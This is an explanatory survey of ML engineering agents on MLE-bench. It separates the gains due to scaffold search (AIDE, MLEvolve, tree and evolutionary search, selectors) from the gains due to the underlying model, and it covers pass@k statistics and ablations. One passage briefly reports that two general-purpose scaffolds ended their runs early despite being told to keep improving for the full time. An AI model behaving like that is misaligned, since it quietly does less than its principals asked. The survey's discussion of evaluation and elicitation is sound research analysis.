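# Attributing gains in machine learning engineering to scaffold search or to the underlying model

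## How an ML engineering agent works and what its score mixes together

Machine learning engineering is the work of turning a dataset and a goal into a trained model that predicts well. It involves cleaning the data, choosing a method, writing the training code, running it and fixing what breaks. Since about 2023, researchers have built AI agents that do this work unattended. Such an agent has two parts. A large language model, called the underlying model or base model, writes the code. An ordinary program around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies prompts and tools, runs the code, records the results and determines what to request from the model next.

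A test score measures the model and scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that people interpret this score in incompatible ways, as a property of the model, a sign of progress in the field, or a property of the whole agent that someone might deploy. When the score rises, either part could be responsible. Researchers often report such gains, but according to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), they rarely address directly how much comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

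### One task from MLE-bench

Much of the evidence comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI benchmark of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The paper rates 22 competitions as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. It rates 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten). The 22 low-complexity competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run.

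One of the 22 is Spooky Author Identification, which Kaggle ran for Halloween 2017. Each item is a sentence by Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft or Mary Shelley, and the entrant must give a probability for each author. The metric is log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true author, averaged over all test sentences. Lower is better. Giving every author a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

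Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a competition ends, so for this competition Chan and colleagues set aside a tenth of the 19,579 labeled training sentences as a new test set and hid those labels from the agent. The agent receives the remaining sentences and the competition's description. It then has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and a single Nvidia A10 GPU. A checking tool reports whether the file has the right format but gives no score. The language model must train a separate model to make the predictions rather than answer from its own knowledge, and the rules forbid looking up other people's solutions.

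A grading script then compares the result with the original human leaderboard. Kaggle's medal cut-offs depend on the number of teams. In a competition with a thousand teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to roughly the first ten places plus 0.2% of the field. For Spooky Author, *MLZero* (2025) lists the cut-offs as 0.2938 for bronze, 0.2700 for silver and 0.1651 for gold, with the median human entry at 0.4188. The bronze cut-off corresponds to assigning the true author a geometric mean probability of about 0.75, and the gold cut-off to about 0.85.

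The benchmark's main score is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that earn a medal of any color. Chan and colleagues ran each agent at least three times on every competition and averaged the results. The medal rate makes scores comparable across very different tasks, but it hides some differences in performance. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports results for four different underlying models on Spooky Author. Their log losses ranged from 0.2175 to 0.2324, but all four earn silver, so they count equally toward the medal rate.

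### One run of AIDE

The scaffold behind the first MLE-bench record is AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), from the company Weco AI. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the base of most later agents of this type. According to *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), the scaffold treats engineering as a search through possible programs. It stores every program in a tree and links each one to the program it came from. A run on Spooky Author would go roughly as follows.

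1. Draft. The tree is empty, so the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task description and a short preview of the data, such as column names and the number of rows. The model returns a brief plan (say, count the words in each sentence and fit a simple classifier) and a single Python file that carries it out. The scaffold repeats this until it has a set number of independent drafts, five by default in Weco AI's *AIDE ML*, the public version of the code.

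2. Execute. The scaffold runs each file; the model has no part in this. The file sets aside some of the labeled sentences, trains on the others, prints its log loss on the sentences set aside (the validation score) and writes predictions for the hidden test set. In the runs by Chan and colleagues a single file could take up to nine hours.

3. Read the output. A second language model reads what the file printed and returns two things, whether the program failed and what validation score it got. The scaffold records both in the tree.

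4. Debug. If a program failed, the scaffold sends the code and the error message to the first model, which repairs the fault and keeps the general approach. The scaffold caps the chain of repairs, at 20 in the MLE-bench runs.

5. Improve. With enough drafts and nothing left to repair, the scaffold picks the working program with the best validation score. It sends the model that code and a summary of earlier attempts. The model makes exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the effect of the change is measurable.

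6. Submit. The cycle continues until the 24 hours run out or the tree holds 500 programs. The scaffold then hands in the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

In this loop, an operator is a kind of request to the model: draft, debug or improve. The search policy is the rule for choosing which program to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy because it keeps extending the current best program. Jiang and colleagues concede that this can leave AIDE stuck on a mediocre idea. The selector is the rule for choosing the final answer, and AIDE picks the program with the best validation score.

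The model supplies nearly all the content, including the ideas, the code, and even the code that computes the validation score. The scaffold stores earlier attempts, keeps the run going, and chooses what to work on next. In AIDE, a few lines of fixed code, rather than the model, choose which program gets more work. External search is exploration that the scaffold directs across many calls to the model. Internal reasoning happens within the model's own output, where models such as OpenAI's o1-preview try out and abandon ideas before answering. A run of AIDE with o1-preview includes both.

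The score also reflects a third component, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Chan and colleagues used to read the outputs in step 3, whichever model they were testing. The entry called "o1-preview with AIDE" therefore includes two language models. Chan and colleagues expected GPT-4o to have a minimal effect because this step is mostly formatting, which seems reasonable.

The selector is less reliable because it has no access to the hidden test score, which determines the medal. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), on a different agent, reports a run on Spooky Author with a final validation score of 0.3040, which would have missed bronze. The same run scored 0.22115 on the hidden test set, comfortably enough for silver. A gap like this harms selection only when it changes the order of the candidates. Chan and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran GPT-4o with AIDE for 100 hours and graded its current best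 program every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell because the selector had replaced a better program with a worse one.

### What goes into a score

A medal rate depends on at least nine factors: the underlying model, the operators, the search policy, the selector, the number of attempts, the hardware, the time allowed, outside knowledge, and the model's recall of solutions it saw in training.

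An attempt is one whole run, however many programs the scaffold tries during it. An agent's pass@1 is the average share of tasks it solves in one attempt, so this score can already reflect hundreds of tries by the model. In one pass through all 75 competitions, o1-preview with AIDE used 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and 15 million output tokens, or about 1.7 million and 200,000 per competition. An agent's pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k independent attempts, as judged by the true grader. Best-of-k is stricter because it counts only the true score of the one attempt that a selector picked from the k without seeing the hidden labels. Papers also present figures for one attempt close to figures for several. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions, but labels this count as descriptive and gives the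 average per run separately.

Hardware made little difference to GPT-4o with AIDE in 2024. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts on the standard machine, 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two GPUs. These differences are well within the noise. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. More time helped somewhat, and the medal rate was 11.8% after 100 hours. These results may not carry over to newer agents, which could make better use of a large GPU. A fair comparison needs a matched budget, meaning each method gets the same time, tokens, money or number of runs.

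Some scaffolds bring in outside knowledge, which is information that neither the task nor the model supplied. Google Research's *MLE-STAR* starts by searching the web for suitable models. MLEvolve has a small library of recommended models for each type of task, which its developers compiled from open-source code and competition sites. Gains from such a library are hard to classify because they come through the scaffold but owe little to its search, and people did part of the work in advance.

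Recall's contribution to the score is the hardest to rule out, since winning Kaggle solutions are public and models train on public text. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, using the average probability it assigned to each token, and found no correlation with its results. When they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to disguise their origin, the medal rate barely moved (8.4% against 8.5%). They also compared medal-winning code with popular public notebooks and found no plagiarism. These results are decent evidence against recall in GPT-4o, but they don't settle the question for models trained later, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about those.

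### Two rows of a leaderboard

AIDE with o1-preview entered the public MLE-bench leaderboard in October 2024 with a medal rate of 17.1% (the original paper gives 16.9%). In February 2026, MLEvolve reached 61.3% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as its main model. These rates correspond to medals in about 13 and 46 of the 75 competitions.

Almost everything changed between the two entries. According to InternScience's project page, *MLEvolve*, the February version of the system already combined a new search method, several specialized agents and a memory of past attempts. The table's finer details come from the June 2026 paper by Du and colleagues, which describes a later run with a newer model.

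| | AIDE, October 2024 | MLEvolve, June 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | o1-preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Operators | Draft, debug, improve | The same, plus three that reuse earlier attempts from one or more branches |
| Search policy | Extend the best program so far | Explore several branches, then concentrate on the top three programs |
| Outside knowledge | None built in | Library of recommended models |
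| Time limit | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| GPU | One A10 | One H200, a far more powerful chip |
| Medal rate | 17.1% | 65.3% |

The leaderboard has no results for AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro or MLEvolve with o1-preview, which would help a great deal to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *MARS* (2026) reports 17.8% for AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but apparently only on the 15 high-complexity competitions, so the figure cannot be compared with the overall rates. The cleaner way to isolate a cause is an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and holds the rest fixed.

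Even with all four results, there might be no single correct way to split the gain. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) lists three possible sources of a leaderboard gain: a more capable model, a better scaffold, or a better match between them. Statisticians call this match an interaction, meaning that the scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MLEvolve would add 10 points to o1-preview but adds 30 to Gemini 3 Pro. The scaffold then accounts for 10 of the 44 points between the two rows if one upgrades the scaffold first, and 30 if one upgrades the model first.

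Whether gains come from the model or from search affects how we judge AI's progress toward automating its own development. Chan and colleagues warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers do, perhaps faster than anyone can understand the effects. If the model accounts for most of the rise in medals, similar gains are more likely in research work that has no specially built scaffold. If search accounts for most of it, the medal rate probably overstates progress toward automated research, because this kind of search depends on a quick automatic score. Kaggle tasks always come with one, but real AI research may lack even a clear problem statement. However, anyone with access to a finished model can add search later, so a safety test could go out of date without any new training. In conference slides, Chan and colleagues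 caution that weak scaffolding already makes it easy to underestimate a model. Drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, sampling or further training, is called elicitation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing across several scaffolds to evaluate a model itself, and counting the scaffold as part of the system to evaluate what someone will deploy. Anyone who sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, has to choose whether it applies to the model or to the deployed system.

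## The arithmetic of one attempt, many attempts and the best attempt

The simplest way to improve a finished agent's results is to run it again. Repetition needs no new training and almost no scaffold, so it is a baseline for more elaborate methods. If eight independent attempts use the same compute as one search and win as many medals, the search is no better than repetition.

### Estimating pass@k

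Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, however. Evaluators run the agent n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass@k with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n on record. There were n − c failures, so C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failed attempts. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record contain no success. If the record has fewer than k failures, the fraction is zero and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

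The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives a short proof. All k attempts in any particular group fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction of groups in which every attempt fails is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

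With 16 attempts and k = 8, a task with no successes gets an estimate of 0. A task with one success gets 0.50, because that success falls into half of all possible groups of eight. Two successes give 0.77 and three give 0.90. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives lower estimates, 0.40 for one success and 0.66 for two. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this substitution gives estimates that are too low on average whenever k is above 1. In effect, it draws attempts with replacement, so the same failure can count several times.

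*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the formula to OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, and stresses that each attempt must be an independent draw. The programs inside a single AIDE run are not independent, because many build on earlier ones. An evaluator who entered 500 programs from one run as n = 500 would get a number with no clear meaning.

### When a selector has to choose

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize a success among the k attempts. This is realistic for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but not for a Kaggle competition, where the labels that decide the medal stay hidden. An agent that must submit one answer gets the best-of-k score, which is lower than pass@k unless its selector always picks a successful attempt when there is one.

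A stricter measure is success on all k attempts, often written pass^k. Its unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) reports both measures for a coding agent run three times on each of 500 real software bugs. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the agent fixed 56.7% of the bugs in an average attempt. It fixed 68.8% at least once in three attempts and 44.8% all three times. If every bug had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 92% and 18%. In fact, all three attempts had the same outcome on 76% of the bugs.

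The two measures can also move separately. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats pass@3 as a ceiling on an agent's capability and pass^3 as a floor on its reliability. When the researchers made the agents' tools fail occasionally, pass@3 stayed roughly stable while pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points.

A selector can lose a medal only when some attempts earn one and others don't. If an agent has a 30% chance of a medal per attempt and makes two independent attempts, both earn a medal 9% of the time and exactly one does 42% of the time, so pass@2 is 51%. A selector that picks the right attempt in three-quarters of the split cases brings best-of-2 to 9 + 31.5 = 40.5%. One that guesses brings it to 30%, the same as a single attempt. The better selector therefore achieves half of the 21-point gain possible from a second attempt.

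Picking the best program by validation score gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In the Spooky Author competition, bronze requires a log loss of 0.2938 or lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program would score 0.285 on the hidden test and all the others would score 0.300. Each program's validation score equals its test score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.010. With one other candidate, the medal-worthy program has the better validation score 86% of the time. With seven others, it has the best score only 55% of the time, because random error could put any of them ahead.

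Selection also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose now that every program would score exactly 0.300 on the hidden test, which earns no medal, with the same random errors in validation. The best validation score among eight such programs averages 0.286, which would be enough for bronze. Among 500 programs, the most that AIDE could produce in an MLE-bench run, the best averages 0.2696, just enough for silver. Real programs from one run often share a validation set and much of their code, so their errors are correlated and selection inflates the best score less than in this example.

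When programs differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true scores and the validation errors follow a normal distribution, the winner keeps on average a share V / (V + E) of its apparent lead over the average program, where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, the winner loses on average half its lead on the hidden test. Rescoring the winner on fresh labels gives an unbiased estimate of its true score, but it doesn't recover a better program that the selector has already discarded.

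### Repeated attempts on MLE-bench

In 2024 Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview with AIDE 16 times on each of the 75 competitions, and GPT-4o with AIDE 36 times. They used the true grader to choose among attempts. The medal rate for o1-preview rose from 16.9% at pass@1 to 34.1% at pass@8. GPT-4o reached 17.0% at pass@6, about the same as o1-preview's rate with a single attempt.

Eight attempts double o1-preview's score, but they would raise it far more if its chance of a medal were the same on every competition. At 16.9% each, it would fail all eight attempts with probability 0.831^8, or about 0.23, so its pass@8 would be 77%. The doubling is much closer to what we would see if the agent won a medal half the time on a third of the competitions and never on the rest, which would give a pass@1 of 16.7% and a pass@8 of 33.2%.

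The odds of winning a medal also appear to vary widely by type of task. In single attempts, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of low-complexity competitions, 8.8% of medium-complexity ones and 10.0% of high-complexity ones. It won none in eight of the 19 task categories, including object detection, image segmentation and fine-tuning language models.

If the agent could solve about a third of the competitions at all, resampling beyond eight attempts would add little, since four attempts would already solve 94% of that third. With a good selector, repeated attempts let the agent reliably solve competitions that it would otherwise solve only occasionally, but the other 50 competitions would need a better model or a search that does more than repeat attempts. AIDE's improve operator does slightly more than that, because it passes the results of earlier programs on to later ones.

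Unfortunately, other populations fit the two published figures too. The table compares three invented ones with the reported results, in percent.

| Chance of a medal per attempt | k = 1 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 24 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9% on every competition | 16.9 | 67.1 | 77.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| 50% on a third, zero elsewhere | 16.7 | 32.8 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 100% on 14.1% of competitions, 3.26% elsewhere | 16.9 | 29.6 | 34.1 | 61.2 | 96.9 |
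| Reported for o1-preview with AIDE | 16.9 | about double k = 1 | 34.1 | – | – |

An agent that always succeeds on 14.1% of competitions and has a small chance on each of the rest would match both the published 16.9% and 34.1%. After 24 attempts it would reach 61.2%, close to the 61.3% that MLEvolve recorded with Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. An agent with even odds on a third of the competitions and no chance on the rest would also roughly match both published numbers, but it would never exceed a third, however many attempts it made. The two published numbers are therefore not enough to determine whether repetition alone, with a perfect selector, could have closed the gap between those two leaderboard rows.

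Chan and colleagues describe pass@6 as roughly double pass@1, which is decent but not decisive evidence for the case where only a third of the tasks are solvable. A long run of failures doesn't prove that a task is unsolvable. An agent with a 3% chance of success per attempt at a competition would fail 16 times in a row about 60% of the time.

### One long attempt

Instead of making more attempts, an agent can make a longer one. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours and raised the cap on programs from 500 to 5,000, the medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals within the first couple of hours and added others slowly after that.

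Six separate 24-hour attempts did better than the 100-hour run, at 17.0%, but this doesn't establish that starting afresh beats persisting. The six attempts take up to 144 hours, and the true grader chose among them, while AIDE's own fallible selector chose the program in the 100-hour run. A fair test of depth against breadth would give both methods the same hours and the same selector.

### Why scores for different k don't compare

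On the same task, pass@k cannot fall as k rises, so an agent's pass@6 will match or beat its pass@1 without any change to the agent. In the MLE-bench results, GPT-4o scores 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one. With six attempts each, o1-preview would lead by roughly two to one. If a new scaffold's best of several attempts is compared with an older scaffold's single attempt, some or all of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

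Even when k is matched, two results may not be comparable, because attempts can involve different amounts of work. AIDE's pass@1 can already be the best of hundreds of candidate solutions, chosen by validation score. The label is still legitimate, since the agent submits one answer without seeing the true grade, but it doesn't mean that the model solved the task in one try. Recent setups allow even more work per attempt. *MLExpert* (2026), which tests a model trained for machine learning engineering, permits 3,000 interaction steps over 12 hours on an H200 chip for each task in MLE-bench Lite.

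Chan and colleagues also tested two general-purpose scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands, which, unlike AIDE, let the model decide when to stop. Both tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although they were instructed to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The pass@1 scores of the three scaffolds therefore reflect very different amounts of computation, and part of AIDE's advantage could come simply from running longer.

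Scaffolds that pool different agents also need a matched baseline. Magnuson and colleagues built two versions of their coding agent, one with an ordinary command line and one with a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state. In a single run of each, each version fixed some bugs that the other missed, so the two seemed to complement each other. To check this, they extended the pass@k formula to mixed teams. If one agent fixes a bug in a of three runs and the other in b of three, the estimated chance that at least one of two runs, one from each agent, fixes it is 1 − (3 − a)(3 − b) / 9.

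With GPT-OSS-120B, the mixed pair fixed 60.0% of the bugs and two command-line runs fixed 64.7%. With Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, the figures were 60.3% and 62.7%. Most of the apparent specialization was random variation between runs. A scaffold that combines several models or agents should therefore get credit for the combination only if it beats the same number of runs by its best member.

### What a report should state

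A pass@k score should be reported with both k, the number of attempts it assumes, and n, the number actually run. The standard formula does not work when n is smaller than k, and its estimates are noisy when n is only slightly larger. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends running at least two to four times as many attempts as k. Chan and colleagues barely met this standard at k = 8. Many papers report only three runs per task, so any pass@3 they give is the share of tasks with at least one success.

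A report should also state how the best attempt was chosen. "Best of eight" could mean the attempt with the best score from the true grader, the one with the best validation score, or the one a person picked after looking through the results. If the selector was something other than the true grader, it helps to report pass@1, best-of-k and pass@k together. The user's practical gain is the difference between pass@1 and best-of-k, and a better selector could still recover the remaining gap to pass@k.

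One pass through MLE-bench at 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Sixteen passes, the number used for the o1-preview estimate, take up to 28,800. Eight attempts at a single competition would use up to 192 GPU-hours, plus the model's tokens. Six GPT-4o attempts match one by o1-preview, but which is the better buy depends on the price of each attempt. Because attempts vary so much in length, cost estimates should include both what the agent used and what the rules allowed.

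Comparing models at one value of k can hide a change in their ranking at another. Training can raise pass@1 and leave pass@20 almost unchanged, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) found for a fine-tuned Qwen model in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Plotting pass@k for every k from 1 upward shows such changes, but it is easy to read too much into an apparent crossing between two curves. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) notes that estimates for neighboring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish a crossing. Yang instead computes the difference between two models on each task and puts a confidence band around the whole curve of differences. Of nine public model pairs tested at commonly used length limits, only one showed a crossing by this standard, and only narrowly. None did after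 correcting for multiple comparisons.

Yang also shows that pass@k depends on the limit set for each attempt. For one pair of models on the same 1,000 problems, the pass@k curves did not cross with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, but there was a statistically supported crossing with 32,000. The shorter limit had cut off 30.6% of one model's answers and 12.2% of the other's, and an answer without a conclusion counts as wrong. Time limits could distort comparisons between ML engineering agents in the same way if one agent tends to be halfway through training a large model when time runs out.

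**Uncertainty.** Scores vary because the same agent does better on some runs than others, and because another set of tasks would have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. For M tasks with N attempts each, the variance of the average pass@1 is

T / M + R / (M × N)

where T is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and R is the average of p(1 − p), which measures luck within a task. More attempts shrink only the term with R. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as if they were 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, almost three times too small.

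Chan and colleagues give the 16.9% on MLE-bench a standard error of 1.1 points, the same value that results from treating all 1,200 attempts as independent. Suppose again that the agent has even odds on a third of the competitions and no chance on the rest. The standard error for pass@1 would then be about 0.8 points if the score describes only these 75 competitions. For an estimate of performance on similar competitions in general, it would be about 2.8 points for pass@1 and 5.4 points for pass@8. Even these larger errors assume that the 75 are a random sample, but engineers picked them by hand from 586 candidates.

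Repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time is a practical way to get such intervals. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of business tasks, does this for pass@1 and keeps all 20 runs of a task together in each draw. Formulas for a single task need more care. Milletarì and Kundu note that a task with no successes gets an estimated standard error of zero. This seems to imply that the agent certainly can't do the task, but the 16 failures at 3% odds show that it might still be able to.

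### Why a curve should stop at n

Singh and Singh prove that extending a smooth curve fitted to pass@1 through pass@8 generally cannot establish pass@1,000, even with an unlimited number of tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n. Success counts pooled across tasks therefore determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, but pass@k depends on powers up to p^k. When k is larger than n, the higher powers are missing, so two populations of tasks can produce identical counts and still have different values of pass@k.

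Singh and Singh tested what an evaluator could conclude from only 16 attempts per problem, the number Chan and colleagues ran for o1-preview. They used a public dataset with 10,000 attempts at each problem by Meta's Llama 3 models. Based on 16 attempts per problem, the larger Llama model's failure rate after 1,000 attempts on a set of competition mathematics problems could have been anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. The full data put it at 3.1%. On a set of programming contest problems, the range was 50% to 78%, and the full data gave 71%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for mathematics narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

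A fitted curve gives a single answer by assuming a shape for the missing part of the distribution, and that assumption can be badly wrong. On a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, a standard beta-binomial model fitted to counts from 64 attempts understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85. Singh and Singh ask that reports separate direct estimates for k up to n from the range of values consistent with the counts beyond n. They also ask that any fitted curve be labelled as a forecast and checked against attempts not used in the fit.

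An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each task. Yang finds that extra tasks are far more useful than extra attempts for detecting a difference between two models at values of k that the data already cover. Measuring performance at a larger k, though, requires more attempts at each task, however many tasks there are. Those attempts are expensive when each takes a day on a GPU, so for most ML engineering agents the measured curve stops at a small k.

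## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the search

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run the same model inside different scaffolds. Three studies have done this on Kaggle tasks. They find that letting the model run and revise its code helps a great deal, but that elaborate rules for choosing which program to revise add little. Some studies in mathematics and biology find larger benefits from elaborate search, mostly under different conditions.

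### Search policies and operators

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, rebuilt AIDE in their own software environment at Meta, then replaced its search policy and its operators separately. They compared AIDE's greedy search with two other policies. Tree search starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child v of the current program u with the highest value of

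Q(v) + c √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here Q(v) is the average validation score found so far in that child's branch, and N is the number of times the search has visited a program. The second term favors branches with few visits, and the constant c sets how strongly. Evolutionary search keeps a small population of programs, picks parents in proportion to their validation scores, modifies one or merges two, and discards the weakest.

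The main experiments used DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. Each agent made 20 attempts per competition, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU for each attempt.

With AIDE's original operators, the search policy hardly mattered. Tree search gave nearly the same medal rate with c at 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and evolutionary search did no better. Switching off AIDE's memory of earlier attempts also made almost no difference.

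Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators, with three changes:

- The prompts ask for simple solutions at first and more complex ones as a program accumulates children.
- When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only earlier attempts that branched from the same point. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs.
- The prompts explicitly encourage the model to reason before it answers.

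Greedy search won medals in 45.5% of attempts with the new operators, compared with 39.8% with AIDE's operators. Replacing greedy search with tree search added about two percentage points. Most of the reported improvement, from 39.6% to 47.7%, therefore came from the operators.

Toledo and colleagues conclude that AIDE's operators were the bottleneck. A search policy can only choose among the programs that the operators produce. If the improve operator keeps returning small variations on one idea, exploring another branch yields similar programs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed three features at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. The new operators also roughly doubled the number of tokens the model generated, and the comparison matched time but not tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from internal reasoning that the new prompts drew out.

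The advantage of tree search over greedy search could easily be noise. In a later set of 20 attempts per competition, the greedy agent with OpenAI's o3 had a standard error of 1.5 points on these 22 competitions. If the two R1 agents had similar standard errors, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2 points, as large as the difference itself.

Toledo and colleagues also reran AIDE with o1-preview, the pairing that set the first MLE-bench record, in a new environment with essentially the same scaffold. The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from a reported 35.2% to 45.9%. The new environment had a much faster GPU, more reliable infrastructure and a limit of four hours per program instead of nine. The experiment doesn't separate these factors, but together they added 10.7 points, more than the new operators and tree search combined. Comparing a new scaffold run in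 this environment with AIDE's published score would have credited those points to the scaffold.

In another test, the agents searched as usual, but the researchers picked the final program by its hidden test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. Using the test score to guide the search as well gave total gains of 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. The final choice accounted for the whole gain for tree and evolutionary search and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents, so misleading validation scores probably also made the greedy agents' searches worse.

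These figures are upper limits, partly because luck contributes to the highest test score among many programs. Still, a better selector might improve results as much as everything else the researchers changed in the scaffold.

The agents' ranking also depended on when the search ended. With R1, greedy and tree search performed clearly differently after three hours, all the agents performed similarly after ten, and meaningful differences reappeared only after 19. In 90-hour runs, AIDE leveled off early. The greedy agent with new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined, while tree search began to decline at around 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising throughout, so the extra search was finding programs that scored higher on validation without actually being better.

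### Iteration, teams, memory and planning

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests larger building blocks. The researchers built one agent with components they could switch on and off, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model throughout. The baseline agent writes a program, runs it, reads the result and revises the program, for up to ten rounds. It can also retrieve documentation and solutions to similar problems. The researchers attempted 4,800 runs across 16 configurations and 100 competitions, and 4,016 produced a valid submission.

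Of the 100 competitions, 75 come from MLE-bench. The other 25 form K-LIVE, a new benchmark of competitions that were still open on Kaggle. Thirteen of these have deadlines and began after the usual training cutoffs, so a model can't have memorized their solutions. The remaining 12 are permanent, many of them for practice, and have public solutions.

The main text suggests that both sets of scores are percentile ranks, but the appendix specifies medal rates for MLE-bench and percentile ranks for K-LIVE. The appendix is almost certainly right, since the paper lists AIDE with o1-preview at 17.1% on MLE-bench, which is its medal rate on the public leaderboard.

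| Configuration | MLE-bench medal rate (%) | K-LIVE percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ten rounds | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| One round, no feedback | 18.7 | 47.2 |
| Three specialized agents | 44.1 | 72.8 |
| Baseline plus memory | 53.8 | 82.1 |
| Baseline plus planning | 53.1 | 81.9 |
| Baseline without retrieval | 41.2 | – |
| All components | 38.7 | 67.4 |

Iteration had by far the largest effect. The medal rate was 18.7% with one round, 38.4% with three, 45.6% with five, 49.8% with seven and 52.4% with ten. The first two extra rounds added 19.7 percentage points, more than the 14.0 points added by the next seven.

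A lay summary on the conference's website attributes most of this benefit to repairing buggy first drafts. In a sample of 500 runs, a third had no errors, 57% hit errors and recovered, and 9% never recovered. But the failure rates suggest that rescuing broken runs explains only part of the benefit. With one round, 22.7% of runs ended without a valid submission, compared with 10.3% with ten. Even if every rescued run had won a medal, this would explain only 12 of the 34 points. The rest must come from improving programs that already worked or from having more programs to choose from.

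The study can't separate those two because it has no independent-sampling control. An agent that wrote ten separate drafts and submitted the one with the best validation score would show how much comes from extra tries alone. The agents also saw their public leaderboard scores between rounds, which MLE-bench normally rules out. K-LIVE ranks agents on that same public leaderboard, so iteration gave them feedback on the measure the study reports. For both reasons, the 34 points may overstate the value of ordinary feedback, and the 52.4% is not comparable with entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard.

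Splitting the work among three agents lowered the medal rate by 8.3 points and took 2.1 times as many tokens. One agent explored the data, another built the solution and a third checked it. In one run, the explorer saved its analysis as "strategy.json", but the builder looked for "analysis.json", found nothing and spent two and a half hours repeating the analysis. Mismatched filenames like this occurred in 12% of the multi-agent runs. A few lines of code could prevent them, so the result is stronger evidence against this team design than against teams in general.

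Memory and planning had small positive effects that were not statistically significant. The paper's design table lists the same components for two configurations (ten rounds, three agents, memory, planning and retrieval), but one scored 43.1% and the other 38.7%. Either the two differ in some way that the table omits, or scores can vary by about four points with no change in design, in which case small differences elsewhere in the paper are hard to trust.

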